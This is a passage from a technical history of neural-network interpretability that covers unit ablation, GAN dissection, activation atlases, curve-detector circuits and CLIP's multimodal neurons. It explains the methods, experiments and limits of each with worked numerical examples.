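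Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls cut accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points and also lowered it on "fountain" and "hot spring". Removing a single unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class for more than half of the units in the layer. Some classes improved slightly, though Zhou and colleagues found no meaningful pattern among them.

The largest of 365 drops will be large partly because it was picked as the largest. To check this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's axes at random, as in the dissection experiment, set one rotated coordinate to zero, and rotated the activations back. Removing a random direction in this way hurt the worst-affected class less than removing a unit did.

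They also confirmed the finding of Morcos and colleagues that removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, but found that it did more damage to the worst-affected class. Both results can hold because a specialized unit matters a great deal to a few classes and hardly at all to the rest.

If a label describes what a unit contributes, it should help predict which class will be worst affected when the unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to make this prediction from a unit's overlap with each labelled concept, using three networks for training and two others for testing. It predicted the class correctly for 38.67% of the units, compared with about 0.3% for uniform guessing among 365 classes, so concept labels do carry some information about a unit's use.

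*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise reports that some units matter for most classes, some for particular classes, and some not at all.

### Twenty units for a ski resort

Removing groups of units can show more than removing single ones. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places. For each scene class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on that class in the training images. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on other images without retraining it.

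The four most important units for "ski resort" matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table's second column gives the accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes, with the two groups weighted equally, so always answering "no" would score 50%.

| Units removed | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
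| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty units were therefore nearly enough to tell ski resorts from other scenes, and the network could barely do so without them. Averaged across classes, removing a class's 20 most important units lowered its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Units among the top four for many classes also tended to match labelled concepts better than units important to one class or none.

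Bau and colleagues used the same units to examine adversarial examples. They altered a photograph of a ski resort so that the network labelled it "bedroom". Activations fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in units for beds, heads and sofas, none of which were in the picture. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those important to the original and target classes.

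### Removing trees and adding doors

Ablating units in an image generator shows their effect in the image itself, whereas ablating units in a classifier shows only which output scores change. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which learn to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real photographs. Each GAN had learned to generate one type of scene, such as churches or kitchens, without object labels.

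They first matched units to objects by dissection, comparing each unit's activations with the output of a segmentation network that marked the objects in the generated images. A match alone can't show that the unit produces the object. To test that, they forced sets of units to zero, or to a constant high value, and generated the same image again. Their measure of the average causal effect is

(share of object pixels with units on − share with units off) / usual share.

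If trees cover 20% of the pixels normally, 30% with the units forced on, and 10% with them forced off, the effect is (30 − 10)/20 = 1.

In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues also tested a generator of church images. When they removed the 20 units in one layer that best matched trees, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3% over 10,000 images. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. This is stronger evidence for the label "tree" than the ski resort experiment is for "snow", because the researchers chose the units by their label and then observed the predicted effect. In the ski resort experiment, which used a classifier, they chose units by the damage their removal caused and looked up the labels afterwards.

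Activating 20 door units added doors to buildings, most easily where there was already a window. The size, style and position of each door suited the building. The same intervention almost never produced a door in the sky or on a tree, so whether a door appears also depends on the later layers.

Some objects could not be removed completely. In generated conference rooms, switching off 20 units for each object erased most of the people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Bau and colleagues suggested that chairs are essential to the generator's conference rooms. Another possibility is that 20 units were too few, since 65 of the 512 units in one layer of a living-room generator matched sofas.

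They also used ablation to repair a generator. They looked at the ten images that activated each unit most and found 20 units associated with visible defects. They then generated 10,000 images that strongly activated these units and compared three versions. The distance in the table is a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better.

| Version | Distance from real photographs | Judged more realistic than the original |
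|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.16 | – |
| Without the 20 defect units | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| Without 20 random units | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The control with random units shows that the improvement depends on which 20 units are removed. The improvement was measured on images chosen for their defects, though, and would probably be smaller for the generator's ordinary output.

### Training networks to be less selective

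All these experiments removed units from networks that had learned to work with them. They can't show whether a network needed to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed the training instead. They minimized

classification error − α · average selectivity,

where the average covers the units in all layers except the output. A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it.

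They trained an 18-layer ResNet on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Setting α = −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as in the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer ResNet lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest positive α tested, and at α = 5 the Tiny ImageNet network reached only about 25%.

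The penalty might only move selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the weighted combinations with the highest class selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty did suppress selectivity overall. But the maximum hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, where scene classifiers have most of their object detectors. In those layers, the class information may just have moved from single units to combinations.

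The results show that networks can classify well with much less class selectivity than they normally learn, but an ordinary network may still use its selective units. The bed unit in AlexNet, for example, matters for recognizing bedrooms, even if another network could learn to recognize them without one. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that ablating selective units in early and middle layers does much more damage in the first few passes through the training data than later.

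### Redundant units and unnatural activations

Ablation can underestimate a unit's importance if another unit does the same job. Suppose a network answers "bedroom" when either of two bed units has an activation above 2, and both have an activation of 3. Removing either one doesn't change the answer, so each appears useless, but removing both makes the network miss the bedroom. Leavitt and Morcos cite work by Amjad and colleagues in which removing units one at a time suggested that selectivity was unimportant, while removing many together suggested that it was beneficial.

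Ablation can also overestimate a unit's importance. If researchers fix a unit at a value it rarely takes, the later layers receive a combination of activations that never occurred in training, and accuracy may fall for that reason alone. On CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues found that setting channels to their average activation lowered accuracy significantly more than setting them to zero. This may be because many units are usually off. A unit with activations of 0, 0, 0 and 8 on four images has an average of 2, which it never takes, while zero is its most common value. For a unit that is almost always on, zero would be the unusual value.

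Removing 492 units together, or forcing 20 door units on, creates unusual combinations of activations. Removing random units as a control helps separate this disruption from the loss of specific information. In Zhou and colleagues' scene network, removing the ten units most important to a class lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40 points on average, while removing ten random units had a negligible effect.

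### Claims that an experiment could refute

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, a second 2020 paper by Leavitt and Morcos, argued that the field relied too much on intuition and appealing pictures. It repeated an example from Ferenc Huszár of a unit that responds to images of random static. The optimal image for this unit may be a plain grey square, because grey is the most probable value of every pixel, even though static almost never looks like that.

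They showed how to turn a vague claim into a testable one:

| Strength | Claim about feature-selective units |
|---|---|
| Very weak | They are the foundation of how networks function. |
| Weak | If they are important, we should find some. |
| Average | If they are necessary for the best accuracy, removing them should lower it. |
| Strong | Removing units for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the units are. |

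The strong version also includes the rival hypothesis that the network relies more on combinations of units. If so, removing a direction that represents curves should do more damage than removing single curve units. Leavitt and Morcos praised GAN Dissection for testing causes, since it showed that changing certain units changes particular objects in the image.

The scene-classifier experiments partly meet the strong standard. Removing a bed unit lowers accuracy on classes in which beds are common, and removing a more selective unit causes a larger drop in its worst-affected class. This is good evidence that many labelled units contribute to specific decisions. It doesn't settle the rival hypothesis, because Zhou and colleagues compared units with random directions, not with directions fitted to a concept, such as those in *Net2Vec*.

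These experiments also did not test images made by activation maximization. Zhou and colleagues identified units from the photographs that activated them most, and Bau and colleagues used a segmentation network. Ablation could test a computed image in the same way. Someone who had seen only the image would predict which classes the network would classify less accurately without the unit, and removing the unit would show whether the prediction was right.

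Later papers still describe the standard as hard to meet. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls for methodological safeguards like those that psychology adopted after many of its findings failed to replicate. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), causal methods come closer to what Leavitt and Morcos asked for, but to guide the repair of a network, a claim would also need a stable causal unit, predictable effects and clear criteria for failure.

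## 2018 to 2019: Explaining decisions and mapping whole layers

A gradient gives a rough estimate of the effect of every unit in a layer at once, whereas ablation needs a separate run of the network for each unit or group removed. In Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Chris Olah, Arvind Satyanarayan and colleagues combined such estimates with pictures of the units to explain single decisions, such as why Inception V1 labels a photograph "Labrador retriever". They replaced each unit's number with its picture because a list of numbered units and their activations means little even to an expert.

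### One photograph, position by position

One of their examples is a photograph of a dog and a cat. In module 4d, Inception V1 represents the photograph as a grid of 14 by 14 positions with 528 channels, or more than 100,000 activations. The 528 activations at one position make up an activation vector.

Olah and colleagues sorted the channels at a chosen position by activation and displayed feature visualizations of the strongest ones. They called this a semantic dictionary. On a dog's head, it might show a floppy ear, a snout and fur. They preferred pictures to words because Inception V1 has several floppy-ear units, which seem to differ in the droopiness, length and surroundings of the ears they respond to. However, any fault in the pictures is also a fault in the dictionary. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, the dictionary could show a car for a photograph of a cat.

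They also made one picture for each whole activation vector. If v is the vector recorded at one position, the optimizer looks for an image whose vector h has a large dot product h · v. Doing this for all 196 positions produces a mosaic called an activation grid. In one version they scaled each tile by the length of v, because the picture alone doesn't show how strongly the layer responded there.

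When the tiles are computed independently, a snout facing left can appear beside one facing right. The code in *Activation Grids* reduces such mismatches by building each tile partly from its own Fourier coefficients and partly from six images that all the tiles share, so similar activation vectors tend to produce similar images. Each tile can still become any image, but some of the agreement between neighbouring tiles comes from the shared images.

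### Estimating each channel's contribution

To connect the pictures to the decision, Olah and colleagues estimated the contribution of an activation a to the score S(c) of class c as

contribution = a · ∂S(c)/∂a.

Suppose a floppy-ear unit has an activation of 5, and its gradient is 0.2 for "Labrador retriever" and −0.1 for "tiger cat". Its contributions are 1 and −0.5. If the rest of the network were linear, setting the unit to zero would lower the first score by 1 and raise the second by 0.5.

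Adding up the contributions of all channels at each position gives a saliency map of the hidden layer, which shows where the evidence is without identifying the features involved. Adding up one channel's contributions over all positions shows how much that feature mattered, but loses the location. Olah and colleagues also applied the method between two hidden layers to find the earlier channels that contributed most to a later one.

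For the maps of positions, they changed the gradient of max pooling to reduce noise. Their version divides the gradient among the values in a window in proportion to their size, instead of sending all of it to the largest. In a window with 1, 6, 0 and 2, the 6 receives two thirds, the 2 receives two ninths and the 1 receives one ninth. They also cancelled the checkerboard patterns left by strides, so these maps do not show the network's exact gradient.

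"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" warned that there was reason to think no existing attribution method was quite right. It used a simple linear one because its displays would work with any other. A linear estimate can fail badly when the network isn't linear. Suppose a score is min(a, 2), where a is a unit's activation. If a is 3, a small change in a has no effect, so the unit's estimated contribution is zero, even though removing the unit would lower the score by 2.

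Olah and colleagues considered attribution between adjacent layers well justified because the relationship there is essentially linear. For layers further apart, they relied on their experience that attributions among high-level features near the output were much more consistent than attributions to pixels. They gave no measurements to support this. Ablation could provide them, by setting each channel to zero and comparing the change in the score with the channel's estimated contribution.

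### A few groups in place of 528 channels

Even a ranked list of channels is long, and many channels respond together. Olah and colleagues therefore used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers as the product of two much smaller ones with no negative entries. Suppose a layer has three positions and three channels, with these activations:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
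|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Position 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Two groups describe this table exactly. Group A has channel weights (2, 1, 0) and appears with strength 2 at position 1 and strength 1 at position 2. Group B has weights (0, 0, 3) and appears with strength 1 at position 3. In module 4d, six groups describe the activations approximately, using 4,344 numbers instead of 103,488. Each group's channel weights define a direction in activation space, which can be visualized like a unit, and the group's strengths form a map over the photograph.

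An example run of their code on the dog-and-cat photograph gave the following contributions to the two scores.

| Group, from left to right in the photograph | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 |

Groups 1 and 2 supply most of the evidence for the Labrador. Groups 5 and 6 support the cat and count against the Labrador, while group 4 supports both about equally.

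The researcher chooses the number of groups and what to factorize. Factorizing the activations, as here, describes what the layer detected, whereas factorizing the attributions would give more weight to whatever caused the decision. Olah and colleagues found that requiring non-negative numbers gave groups that seemed more meaningful but made the description less efficient. The groups apply to only one photograph and must be recomputed for each new one. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) uses a related factorization to find features in language models.

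Olah and colleagues also imagined people using such displays during training to correct a network's reasons as well as its answers. They warned that this would optimize the network to look right in the display, and that it could mislead the people who relied on it.

### Changing what the optimizer adjusts

All these displays use computed images, whose appearance depends on how the program stores them. A program can adjust any set of numbers that determines an image, provided it can compute how the image changes with each number. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, by Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues, explored more unusual choices than Fourier coefficients.

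One choice is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network of the kind that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had evolved to make fooling images. A CPPN computes each pixel's colour from the pixel's position, so it can draw an image at any resolution. Mordvintsev and colleagues sent the gradient from the chosen unit back through the image to the CPPN's weights and adjusted the weights. The resulting images look like paintings made with beams of light. Changing one weight can alter the picture everywhere, so broad shapes appear first and fine details follow.

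The objective and the network under study are the same as in ordinary feature visualization, so the luminous style must come from the CPPN. Deeper CPPNs also gave finer detail than shallow ones. A viewer could not tell from one such picture whether a smooth curve reflected the unit's preference or the kind of curve that a CPPN produces easily.

Their second case was the surface of a three-dimensional model, such as the Stanford Bunny, a standard test object in computer graphics. Software stores the surface colours as a flat image, the texture, with a map that assigns each part of it to a part of the model. Optimizing a flat image and wrapping it around the bunny leaves visible seams, and the patterns vary in size and direction. Mordvintsev and colleagues instead optimized the texture through views of the finished object:

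1. Start with a random texture, stored as Fourier coefficients.
2. Draw the textured object from a random angle.
3. Run this view through the network and compute the gradient of the objective with respect to its pixels.
4. Use the map to carry the gradient back to the texture, update it, and return to step 2.

The bunny's shape never changes. Because the texture has to excite the unit from many angles, the seams disappear and the patterns are oriented consistently. The random views serve a similar purpose to the random shifts and rotations in the 2017 recipe.

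They also revisited style transfer, which had worked well almost exclusively with variants of VGG. Some researchers suspected that other networks discard information that style transfer needs. Storing the image as scaled Fourier coefficients gave attractive results with a network that had previously failed. Their version also used random transformations, which not all earlier attempts had used, so the coefficients may not fully explain the improvement. The earlier failures were still at least partly failures of optimization, so a bad image is weak evidence that a network lacks the relevant information.

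### A map of one layer

An activation grid covers one photograph. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, extended the idea to a million. They made an activation atlas of a layer as follows:

1. Run one million ImageNet training photographs through Inception V1. For each, record the activation vector at one random position away from the edges.
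2. Arrange the vectors in two dimensions using UMAP, an algorithm that tries to place similar vectors close together.
3. Lay a grid over this arrangement and average the vectors within each cell.
4. Compute an image for each average and display it in its cell.
5. Label the cell with the class to which its vectors contribute most on average, using the same linear estimate as before.

For step 4 they changed the objective to

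(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ,

where v is the average vector and h is the vector that the computed image produces. This is the dot product multiplied n times by the cosine of the angle between h and v. Let v be (1, 0) and compare two images, one with h = (3, 4) and one with h = (2, 0). The plain dot product prefers the first, by 3 to 2, although most of its activation lies in the wrong direction. With n = 1 the scores are 1.8 and 2, so the second wins. Carter and colleagues found that this helped, as did rescaling the activation space, but did not fully understand why the rescaling worked.

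The atlas of module 4c has a region of animal heads, which gives way to fur, then to legs standing on the ground, then to bare ground, beaches and water. Another region shows people. ImageNet has very few classes for people, and the cells in this region contribute to classes for things people hold, wear or do, such as "flute", "bow tie" and "basketball". Skin colour in these pictures is fairly uniform, and Carter and colleagues suspected that this reflected the training photographs.

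Comparing layers shows how the network assembles classes. In module 4c, separate cells show sand and water, and both contribute to "sandbar". In module 5b, some cells show sand and water together. In module 4d, the cells that contribute to "fireboat" show windows, cranes and water. The window cells contribute even more to "streetcar", so the water helps the network distinguish a fireboat from a streetcar.

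An atlas can also cover just one class. In Google's announcement, Carter (2019) describes the one for "red fox", which shows pointed ears and white snouts but also snowy and wooded backgrounds.

### Predicting which patch changes the label

Carter and colleagues then used atlases to predict the network's mistakes. For two similar classes, they arranged the pictures by how much more each direction contributed to one class than to the other, and looked for anything that didn't belong.

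| Correct class | Competing class | Unexpected picture on the competing side | Patch to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel | Scuba diver | Round, shiny metal | Steam locomotive |
| Grey whale | Great white shark | Red stitching on white | Baseball |
| Frying pan | Wok | Noodles | Noodles |

They suspected that some features respond to both locomotives and air tanks, and others to both a baseball's stitching and a shark's teeth and gums. Pasting a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale changed the top label to "great white shark", and pasting a larger one changed it to "baseball".

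To test the effect on more than one photograph, they tried ten patches on 1,000 training photographs of the class in question. The patches produced the predicted label in about two photographs out of five, and in about half when they chose the most effective size and corner for each photograph. The second figure overstates how often a single attempt works, because it counts only the best of several. They also compared each patch with one of random noise, to check that the patches did more than cover up evidence for the correct class. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* gives a success rate of 45% for the noodles and up to 93% for some other patches.

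These predictions were made from the atlas and checked on photographs that had not individually suggested them, so they are much better evidence than agreement between a picture and someone's impression of it. But the cells also carried class labels, which pointed to "steam locomotive", "baseball" and "carbonara", and someone who had only the labels might have chosen the same patches. The experiment therefore tests the atlas as a whole. Comparing people who had the pictures with people who had only the labels would show how much the pictures contributed.

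Carter and colleagues acknowledged that many pairs of classes yield no such patch, that not every odd picture leads to an effective one, and that they had tested only one network. Automatically generated adversarial patches work far more reliably, but the baseball is interesting because people found it by studying the network. In *Shark or Baseball?*, a WIRED article republished by MacSurfer, Jeff Clune, who had worked on the fooling images, called the atlas a useful step but said its use was somewhat limited for now. Olah told the magazine that people doing this kind of work often worry that "maybe you're fooling yourself".

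### What averaging and the layout can distort

The average of two activation vectors may not resemble either one. If a cell contains (4, 0) and (0, 4), the average is (2, 2), and its picture would combine two features that never occurred together in the sample. The risk depends on the size of the cells. The interactive atlas on Distill offers grids from 20 by 20 to 320 by 320. With a million vectors, the average cell holds at least 2,500 in the coarsest grid and about ten or more in the finest. Carter and colleagues warn that the wrong size can hide important features.

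Clustering the original vectors would avoid part of this problem, because the centre of a cluster lies close to vectors the network produced. Carter and colleagues tried several clustering methods but found the pictures worse and harder to interpret. They kept the grid for that reason, and because it lets a viewer zoom in without losing the arrangement. Many image priors were also chosen partly for how the pictures looked.

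The arrangement reduces hundreds of dimensions to two, so it can't preserve all the distances. A viewer can follow a path from water to beach to rocky cliffs, or from one person to a crowd, but Carter and colleagues drew these paths afterwards on the flat map and didn't know what they correspond to in the original space. Different UMAP settings can also give a different map. Atlases of two layers, or of two slightly different networks, are hard to compare because similar features land in unrelated places.

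The labels have a similar weakness. How much a patch of water contributes to "sandbar" depends on the rest of the photograph, but the label reflects only the average across photographs. In early layers the average contributions are so small that the labels are fairly arbitrary.

An atlas also shows only responses to what its photographs contain, so it would miss a response to something absent from ImageNet. Activation maximization of a single unit might still reveal that response.

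### From units to directions

Szegedy and colleagues had argued in 2013 that the space of activations matters more than single units, but left open which of its many directions to examine. The Distill researchers took their directions from the activations that real photographs produce. Carter and colleagues compared units to letters and the atlas to a collection of common words. A unit that responds to both cats and cars is less of a problem in this approach, because the other units active at the same position usually show which of the two is present.

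A direction found this way describes the activations at one kind of position and may combine several features. The cells in module 5b that show sand and water together could represent a new feature for sandbars, or just the sum of a sand direction and a water direction. Carter and colleagues recognized that the atlas loses this structure and thought matrix factorization might recover some of it, though they didn't know how. Activations alone also don't show how the network computes one layer from the previous one, and *Visualizing Weights* later applied many of the same methods to the weights between units.

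## 2020 to 2021: From images of neurons to circuits and multimodal neurons

To find out how a network computes one layer from the previous one, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, turned to the weights between units. They made three claims:

- Features are the basic elements of a neural network. A feature is a direction in activation space, often a single unit, and researchers can study and understand it rigorously.
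- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks and tasks.

They called these claims deliberately speculative and compared them to Theodor Schwann's three 1839 claims about cells, the last of which was badly wrong. They had only anecdotal evidence for the claim about different networks, such as curve units in AlexNet, Inception V1, VGG and a ResNet. Their evidence for the other two claims came from close study of a few groups of units, especially ten units in module 3b of Inception V1 that respond to curves.

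### Ten curve detectors

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (*Curve Detectors*, 2020) chose to study these units because curves are only a modest step beyond edges, which most researchers agree networks detect, and because artificial curves are easy to draw. They split the claim that the units "detect curves" into four parts: curves cause the response, rather than just accompanying its cause; the units respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures; they have no second, unrelated function; and together they cover all orientations.

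Feature visualization mainly supports the causal part. Every computed image for these units showed curves, even with the diversity term from *Feature Visualization*. The image prior probably doesn't explain the curves, because the usual priors favour smooth patterns but no particular orientation, and the ten units gave curves at different orientations. The images also make it unlikely that a unit responds about as strongly to something other than curves. But like any optimal stimulus, they show only what produces the strongest responses.

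### Photographs at every level of activation

Cammarata and colleagues examined weaker responses by sampling photographs across the whole range of activations for unit 379. They used the sum before the ReLU, which also shows how far a photograph is from activating the unit.

| Sum before the ReLU | Typical photographs |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the computed image |
| Weakly positive | Curves that are too flat, slightly turned or otherwise imperfect |
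| Near zero | Mostly straight lines or no arcs |
| Strongly negative | Curves turned by more than 45 degrees |

Many of the photographs that activated unit 379 most strongly showed clocks, so someone who saw only these photographs might have called it a clock detector. The team computed images to see which part of each photograph mattered, and these images showed the curves. To make each image, the team multiplied each activation in module 3a by its weight to unit 379 and visualized the resulting combination of units.

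Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. Activations differed clearly between the groups. He had noticed no curve in some of the photographs that activated the unit, but the images computed from the contributions revealed subtle curves in many of them. This is weaker evidence than the blind labels because he could see those images when he rechecked the photographs.

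The unit is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. Strong activations are so rare that most photographs labelled as curves produce little or no response. The team attributed this at least partly to labelling errors, so they also measured how much each kind of photograph contributes to the unit's average output. If one patch in 1,000 gives an activation of 500 and 100 in 1,000 give 5, each group adds 0.5 to the average. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves supplied 55% of the output. The team could explain the remaining 45% only as labelling errors or misfires on noisy images.

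### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

Photographs of curves differ in many ways at once, so Cammarata and colleagues also drew their own curves, varying orientation and radius in small steps. These drawings activated the units by up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. The drawn arcs had no background or clock face, so the response does not depend on an object that usually accompanies curves. The units also responded across changes in colour and to both filled and unfilled shapes.

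The unit was shown drawn angles to test whether any shape with the right orientation would activate it. It responded when either side of the angle lined up with its preferred curve, and most strongly when both sides roughly did. Each step in rounding the corner raised the strongest response. The unit therefore responds most strongly to curves but also somewhat to edges and angles.

Barely visible changes in the orientation or radius of the drawings moved the activation by several standard deviations, so the units are fragile even for simple shapes. This fragility was not apparent from the computed images.

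To compare the ten units, the team rotated photographs that activated one of them. As that unit's activation fell, the unit for the next orientation became more active. This shows that the units respond to rotated versions of the same photographs. Ten separate pictures of curves would not have shown this, because the units behind them could still do different things in practice. The ten units leave gaps at some angles, which other units that respond to two orientations help to fill.

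### Reading the weights

Olah and colleagues then asked whether the weights into a curve unit would produce this behaviour. A grid of weights, one for each nearby position, connects each earlier unit to each later one, and for the curve detectors this grid is 5 by 5. As with the weights of AlexNet's second layer, a reader can't interpret the grid without knowing what the two units respond to. Once feature visualization has identified both as curve detectors, the grid shows where the later unit requires smaller curves.

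As an invented example, suppose an early unit responds to short arcs that bulge upwards, and its weights to a later unit are a 3 by 3 grid with the rows (−1, 2, −1), (2, −1, 2) and (−1, −1, −1). The positive weights form an arch.

| Positions where the early unit has an activation of 1 | Sum in the later unit |
|---|---|
| Along the arch: top centre, middle left, middle right | 6 |
| Across the middle row | 3 |
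| Everywhere, as in a repeating texture | 0 |

The real weights have the same pattern. Early curve units with an orientation similar to the later unit's have positive weights along the shape of the curve and small negative or zero weights around it. Those with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the curve. The pattern rotates with the later unit's orientation. Olah and colleagues saw no sign in the weights of a second cause of activation, although they did not understand many of the smaller weights. The grids are also approximate because they ignore a ReLU that the network applies after combining the earlier channels into a smaller number and before applying the 5 by 5 filter.

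In the next module, the units with strong weights from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces. Later layers therefore probably use the curve response, though ablation is a more direct test of this.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) described the full sequence of steps from pixels to curves and rebuilt it by hand. Rohin Shah's summary in his *Alignment Newsletter* explains that edge filters combine into lines and early curves, which combine into the final curve detectors. He reports that one researcher set the weights, around 50,000 parameters, without looking at the original network. This was feasible because many units are rotated copies of one another, which he says reduces the amount to understand by a factor of about 50. The artificial units responded much like the originals to drawn curves over a range of radii and orientations, but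 performed less well on colours and textures.

The replacement shows that the algorithm the researchers described is enough to produce the response to drawn curves. For those curves, this rules out the possibility that their reading of the weights was just a plausible story made up afterwards. It doesn't show that the original units do nothing else, and the weaker performance on textures means that part of the mechanism is missing from the replacement.

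Cammarata and colleagues expected the study to take a week, but it took months. They wrote that they had understood the basics of the curve units at first glance, from the computed images and photographs, and they were right. A quick reading would have been less reliable for unit 406 in module 4a, which looks like a detector for upward curves that also responds at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

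### Circuits for dogs and cars

The same approach revealed features that nobody had been looking for. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes units that respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. Olah and colleagues think these units help find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

For complex features, drawing test images takes more effort, so the argument relies more on the computed images and the weights. In one Inception V1 circuit, separate units across three layers respond to dog heads facing left and right. The two groups inhibit each other, and later units combine them and respond to heads facing either way. Units for a head with a neck receive positive weights from a head unit only on the side where the head should be. Olah and colleagues planned to test this account by editing the weights but had not yet done so.

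Shah compares the computed images to informative variable names in a program. A misleading name can make a reader misunderstand the program, which is why polysemantic units are such an obstacle. If the unit for cats, foxes and cars has a strong weight to a later unit, the weight alone doesn't show which of these meanings is relevant to the later unit. If two connected units have five meanings each, there are 25 possible pairs of meanings but only one set of weights.

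Olah and colleagues found a case where the network itself seems to create this ambiguity. A unit in module 4c responds to cars and detects them from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next module, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly respond to dogs. They call this superposition and believe it lets the network use fewer units, as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

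As an invented example, suppose a car raises each of 100 dog units by only 0.1. A later unit that gives each of them a weight of 0.1 receives a total of 1, enough to detect the car. A dog that raises one of the units to 1 adds just 0.1 to that total. But if the dog raises ten units to 1, the total is also 1, and the later unit responds as it would to a car. No single unit's picture would explain the car feature. Partly for this reason, Gorton (2024) re-examined the curve detectors with sparse autoencoders.

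### CLIP and the Spider-Man unit

All these units came from networks trained to choose among a fixed set of labels. In January 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP, which consists of an image network and a text network. The image network is convolutional in the versions discussed here. OpenAI trained the two networks together on images and captions from the internet, so that an image scores higher with its own caption than with other captions. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each possible class and picks the one with the highest score. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on those classes.

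In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the last convolutional layer of the image network. Their best-known example is a neuron that responds to Spider-Man. They compared it with a cell recorded by Quiroga and colleagues (2005) and with a unit in Inception V1.

| Input | Cell in a human brain | Unit 244 in CLIP | Unit 483 in Inception V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
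| Photographs | Halle Berry, also in costume | Spider-Man in costume, and spiders | Faces of people in general |
| Drawings | Sketches of Halle Berry | Comics, drawings and spider icons | No significant response |
| Written words | "Halle Berry" | "spider" and others | No significant response |

Quiroga and colleagues had recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain. According to Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, the Halle Berry cell did not respond to other famous actors. The Spider-Man unit is less specific, since it also responds to other heroes and villains from the films and comics. Goh and colleagues therefore distinguished such units from the hypothetical "grandmother neuron", which would respond to only one person.

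OpenAI called the finding a clue that artificial and natural vision may share the mechanism of abstraction. The comparison supports only the claim that CLIP's neurons and the brain's cells respond similarly. CLIP's training rewards it for treating a photograph and a drawing alike if they have similar captions, but the recordings do not show that the brain's cells acquire their responses this way.

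### How the researchers sorted the units

Goh and colleagues studied units using computed images, photographs and a new test, in which they printed English words as images and recorded which words activated each unit most. They sorted units by hand into families, including regions, people, emotions, brands and art styles. In a sample of 50 units, they judged 76% to be interpretable, 18% polysemantic with understandable parts, and 6% uninterpretable. Their 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share, 64% to 88%, accounts for sampling error but not for disagreement between people about what counts as interpretable.

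The researchers studied a few units more closely, using the same approach as for the curve detector. For a unit that responds to Donald Trump, they labelled about 650 images at different levels of activation. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to him. They also collected photographs of eleven people speaking at a microphone, and the unit responded less strongly to his associates Mike Pence and Steve Bannon than to Trump.

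A unit's strongest examples aren't enough to show what it usually responds to. In more than 400 labelled images, the strongest activations of one unit for a region of Africa came mostly from flags, country names and similar national associations. Its medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to depend mostly on people's ethnicity. An image that maximized the unit's activation could show a flag without showing this more common response.

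Goh and colleagues noted that these plots show how often a given activation corresponds to a category, but not how many images of that category the unit misses.

### Faceted feature visualization

A single computed image can't easily show that a unit responds to a face, a logo and a written word. It tends to mix them or show only one. Goh and colleagues therefore let the researcher choose a theme, called a facet, and steer the image towards it:

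1. Collect images of the theme, such as faces, and a set of ordinary images.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from the activations g(x) of an earlier layer. Its weights are w.
3. Compute an image x that maximizes

f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x))).

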